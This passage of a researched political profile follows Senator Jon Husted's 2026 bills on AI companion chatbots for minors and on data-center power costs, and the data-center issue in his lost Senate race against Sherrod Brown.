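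| | Tier I: education | Tier II: companionship | Tier III: mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any minor with an account | Any minor with an account | Only under a licensed professional's supervision |
| Notice that it is not human | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every hour | At the start, then every hour |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every 90 minutes | Every hour |
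| Memory of earlier conversations | Allowed | Banned, except to comply with the act | Allowed |
| Crisis counseling by the chatbot | No specific ban | Banned | Banned |

In every tier, companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations with minors or posing as a romantic partner. They would also have to alert parents to suicidal talk.

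The bill excludes customer service bots, business and research tools, and game characters that can talk only about the game. *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), from Husted's office, presented the exclusions for customer service and games as an answer to industry concerns. Few of these products had companionship as their primary purpose, so the exclusions mainly remove doubt. The new bill is broader than the first in that it also covers educational chatbots. Duolingo's practice partner, which the first bill probably did not cover, could now fall under Tier I.

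The new bill would make signing up much easier for the girl in Toledo. It drops the freeze on existing accounts and replaces age verification with an "age assurance" that includes her age and date of birth. It does not define the term or require the company to check what she enters. She would have to give a parent's contact details, but the parent would no longer have to consent before she could use the chatbot. If she entered a second email address of her own instead, the alerts would go there. The bill eases the privacy problem by giving up much of the control Husted had promised parents a year earlier.

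The ban on memory may matter more to her than any of the notices, because her companion could not build on what she had told it the evening before. Teenagers presumably grow attached to these programs in large part because the programs can build on earlier conversations.

The new privacy rules would bar companies from targeting advertising at minors based on their conversations or inferred emotions, and from sharing minors' data with anyone else without a parent's verified consent. Minors would get a simple way to delete their chat history. The safe harbor and the earlier clause limiting the use of age data are gone. The press release again went further than the bill. It mentioned risk assessments before companies release higher-risk chatbots, but the text requires only a program for monitoring Tier III chatbots, training staff and keeping records.

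In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) recommends several measures in the new bill, including parental controls, clear exclusions and safeguards for conversations about suicide. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and would instead let parents mark a child's device once, so that apps could recognize a minor without collecting more data. That would also close the gap created by the second email address, at least on devices that parents set up.

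In June 2026 Husted also joined three other senators on the SIMS Act, which would punish people who own or operate chatbots designed to simulate a child in sexually explicit conversations. "Inventions can be used both for good and bad," he said in *Husted introduces bill to protect kids from sexually explicit AI chatbots* (2026). He does not appear to have commented publicly on extreme risks from AI, such as systems that escape human control.

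### How far the bills got

None of the AI bills Husted led is known to have passed a committee. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the CHAT Act after referring it to committee, according to Congress Docket's *CHAT Act* (2025), and the deepfake bill and the DeepSeek ban had not moved past referral either. The same seems to be true of S. 1110. CHAT Act 2.0 had received no votes by late August, according to PolicyRisk's *CHAT Act 2.0*.

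The rival GUARD Act got further than the CHAT Act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, whereas the CHAT Act relied on parental consent. By May 2026 a committee had approved it and it was on the U.S. Senate's calendar for the full chamber to consider. Husted had signed on to support the Kids Online Safety Act in December 2025, and a committee also approved that bill unanimously on 5 August 2026, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

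The CHAT Act was probably hurt by the fact that Husted was not on the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, introduced a chatbot bill with the Democrat Brian Schatz in April 2026. He therefore had little reason to spend the committee's time on a first-term senator's version.

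## Data centers, the 2026 election and the end of his term

Husted's bill on the power costs of data centers came closer to becoming law than any other AI bill he led. He introduced it in July 2026, while his election opponent was attacking him for bringing so many data centers to Ohio.

Husted had no opponent in the Republican primary that May. Sherrod Brown, who had served three terms in the Senate before Bernie Moreno beat him by 3.6 points in 2024, won the Democratic nomination with 89 percent of the vote. By mid-April Brown had raised $24 million and Husted $10 million. Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47, and Democrats saw Ohio as a state where they might win one of the four more seats they needed. Advertising spending eventually passed $500 million, according to Columbus Dispatch reporting cited in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026).

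### Brown's advertisements

By the summer of 2026 Ohio had about 240 data centers, and OpenAI was planning another in Pike County, in southern Ohio, that it called the country's biggest. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more. Data centers had "barely registered" with candidates a year earlier, according to *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* (Gearino, 2026).

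Brown began his attack in July. In one advertisement, a narrator said Husted had "been called the face of data centers in Ohio" and asked who he was really working for, according to Donaldson's *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*. Husted's opponents called him that, WVXU reported in *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat*. In another advertisement, Brown accused him of having "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to the state. Brown also said Husted had pushed the legislature to give the companies $2.5 billion in tax breaks.

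The size of that figure is plausible, given how much revenue Ohio lost to the sales tax exemption in 2025 alone, but Husted had backed the exemption, not created it. "Face of data centers" fairly described his public role for six years, but "force-fed" was unfair because the companies wanted to build in Ohio and many local officials wanted them there.

Husted's campaign accused Brown of hypocrisy. Donaldson found an old news release in which Brown, then a senator, had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio about a decade earlier. That is inconsistent, though praising one company's investments is much less than spending six years recruiting companies, as Husted did. Brown could also say that hardly anyone objected to data centers at the time, but the same defense applies to much of Husted's record.

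Construction unions made the issue awkward for Brown because their members build data centers. Their support for the projects initially made Brown and other Democrats reluctant to attack, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026). At a crowded public hearing in Millersport, east of Columbus, union leaders argued that data centers meant good jobs, but residents saw them as outsiders and groaned. In the Senate race, the electrical workers and the plumbers and pipefitters endorsed Brown, while the operating engineers and the building trades council in Cleveland endorsed Husted.

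### How Husted's position moved

Husted had started talking about power costs before the advertisements appeared. On 4 March 2026 he attended a White House event on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others promised to build, bring or buy the power for their new AI data centers. *Husted attends roundtable with president on lowering energy costs* (2026), published by his office, quotes him as saying, "Requiring companies to fund their own power protects working people from higher bills." The pledge was voluntary and did not require companies to do this.

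He went further in late July, telling the Statehouse News Bureau that Ohio should stop awarding the big tax break he had once backed. He said data center companies had done a "terrible job" of explaining their value and had "earned that backlash". He complained that they had not been forthcoming about construction jobs and lower property taxes, and had not offered to pay local communities' energy bills.

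Most of this was criticism of how the companies had promoted their projects, which Husted still thought were worth having. He changed his position on only one policy, the tax break, and as a US senator he no longer had any power over it.

In the same interview he said that the federal government had little business regulating data centers, and that local governments and residents should decide. His campaign repeated this in August, calling data centers "a local decision". That is a reasonable answer for someone who doesn't want a data center nearby, but it doesn't help with electricity bills, because a utility can spread the cost of new power lines over all its customers, including those in a town that rejected the project.

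### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Husted's bill, S. 5028, was meant to deal with those costs. He introduced it on 16 July, and the Senate referred it to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, according to ourcongress.app's *S. 5028*. He did not sit on that committee either. Sivaraman notes that Brown had released an advertisement attacking Husted the day before he introduced the bill. This does not prove that the advertisement prompted it, since Husted had supported the White House pledge in March. But Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on 18 June, so Husted had had four weeks to follow them.

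The U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* sets out a standard for "large-load" customers. The term covers only businesses that request or sign a new electricity contract after the bill becomes law, for facilities that mainly store data or run computers and need at least 100 megawatts at peak on a single site. That is about as much power as 80,000 American homes use on average.

Suppose a company wants to build a 200-megawatt data center near Lima, in northwestern Ohio, and the utility needs a new substation and power line costing $300 million to serve it. Without special terms, the utility might recover part of that money from all its customers over several decades. If the company closed the site after five years, households could end up paying for equipment nobody needed. Under the standard, the company would have to provide money or financial guarantees before work began. Its rates would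 have to cover the full extra cost of the equipment, even if it ended its contract early. The same would apply to any new power plant the utility had to build for it.

The bill's standard covers only the cost of upgrades. A large new data center can also raise electricity prices for everyone by competing for power from existing plants.

The larger weakness is that no state would have to adopt the standard. State regulators, and utilities that set their own rates, would have to start considering it within one year and decide within two, but they could reject it. They could skip the process if, before the bill became law, their state had adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one, or voted on one in its legislature. The bill does not explicitly require that the legislature voted in favor.

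Husted's office wrote in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026) that states would have to "consider establishing standards". The next sentence said that the bill "ensures" that large customers, not families, pay, but the bill only requires states to consider standards. WVXU also reported a stronger version, in which the bill would require data center companies to pay for the power they use and to return excess electricity to the grid. The bill's text contains no rule about excess electricity.

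The bill might still have had some effect, because regulators required to hold a proceeding must at least hear the case for charging data centers more. But many were doing so anyway. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way in the states, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

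Other members of Congress wanted stronger measures. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed to guarantee that data centers would not raise consumers' rates at all. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, called for a national moratorium on new data centers and said the House version of Husted's bill was "not nearly enough".

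### Two failed attempts in the Senate

The House nevertheless passed its version by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September. The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reports that Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected that the standard was voluntary. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would force the largest users to finance the grid equipment they needed. Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to Heinrich's request.

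Husted told the Senate that data centers support "almost every aspect of modern life". He argued that if people believed every new one would raise their utility bills, communities would reject them, construction would slow and China would gain ground. He had told companies for years that Ohio wanted their data centers, and he now presented the legislation as a way to keep the public from stopping them.

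Republican leaders tried again to take up the bill on 30 September but lost, with 57 votes in favor and 43 against when they needed 60, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted yes: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. Republicans held 53 seats, so all of them must have voted yes too, and every no vote must have come from the Democratic side.

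Democrats did block the bill, as Republicans complained, but a Republican blocked the mandatory alternative. John Thune, the majority leader, argued that after such a lopsided House vote, Democrats could only be trying to deny Republicans a win before the election. Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, called the bill "toothless". Both were probably right. A weak bill would have done some good without stopping Congress from passing a stronger one later, but it would also have given Husted something to show voters five weeks before the election. Husted overstated his case for urgency when he told the Senate that the bill was the only available path that would "lower electricity prices". At best, it would have kept some future costs off people's power bills.

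### The Republican memo

In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, sent leading AI companies a private memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". Axios obtained the memo and reported on it in *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*. The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". It wanted the companies to explain who benefits from a data center, who pays and why a community should want one.

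The committee wrote that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," according to Signal Ohio, which also obtained the memo. The committee called the contest a dead heat, although Brown led by 8 points in two recent Fox News polls.

The memo is good evidence that Republican strategists were worried, but weaker evidence of why voters were leaving Husted. The committee wanted the industry's help, and Signal Ohio read the memo as a request for money. If that reading is right, the committee had a reason to stress the one problem that AI companies might pay to fix. Blaming the companies was also easier for the party than blaming Trump. Husted's campaign denied that data centers would decide the race.

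### Why Husted lost

Brown won on 3 November with 2,354,302 votes to Husted's 2,104,029, or 50.2 percent to 44.9. The margin was about nine points better for the Democrats than in 2024, when Brown lost.

Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote on election night, in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, that data center expansion and the cost of living both "played heavily" in the campaign. Before the vote, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity, which had "given away the Republican advantage" in Ohio (Stevenson). He also thought that economic worries had made the state competitive.

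The results in other states support Niven. Ohio's seat was one of eight that Democrats took from Republicans in states Trump had carried in 2024, and Husted's record as lieutenant governor had no bearing on the races in Texas or South Carolina. Brown was also an unusually strong candidate who had run well ahead of the Democratic presidential ticket in 2024, even though he lost. Trump's unpopularity and Brown's popularity might have been enough to beat Husted even if data centers had not been an issue.

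Trump's unpopularity was probably the largest cause of Husted's defeat. Data centers probably lost him some votes too, but the evidence does not show that they lost him the seat. Brown won by about 250,000 votes, so the issue decided the election if 125,000 people who would otherwise have voted for Husted, fewer than 3 percent of voters, switched to Brown because of it. Neither the polls nor the memo can show whether that many did. Data centers are also hard to separate from living costs, since one of the main complaints about them was that they raised electricity bills.

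### Leaving the Senate

In his farewell speech on 18 November, Husted looked back on 25 years in elected office (Kasler, 2026, *Husted says farewell after losing election*). He focused on the economy of Ohio, which CNBC had ranked 34th among the states for business in 2010 and first in 2026. "I was part of most of it, and I led much of it," he said. In the excerpts that his office released and The Highland County Press printed, he mentioned AI only in passing, saying that even people's "AI and online life" depended on Ohio's supply chain.

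Husted's office credited him with getting four bills signed into law. It had listed the first three in January, none of which concerned AI (Sen. Jon Husted's office, 2026). One made it easier to move drugs from prescription to over-the-counter sale, another reversed a Biden-era energy rule for appliances, and the third renewed funding for research on Great Lakes fisheries. The fourth came later in 2026 and is very unlikely to have been one of the AI bills he led, since none of those is known to have passed the Senate.

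Husted remains a senator until 15 December. As of 5 December, Brown had not yet taken the oath for the rest of the term, which runs until January 2029.
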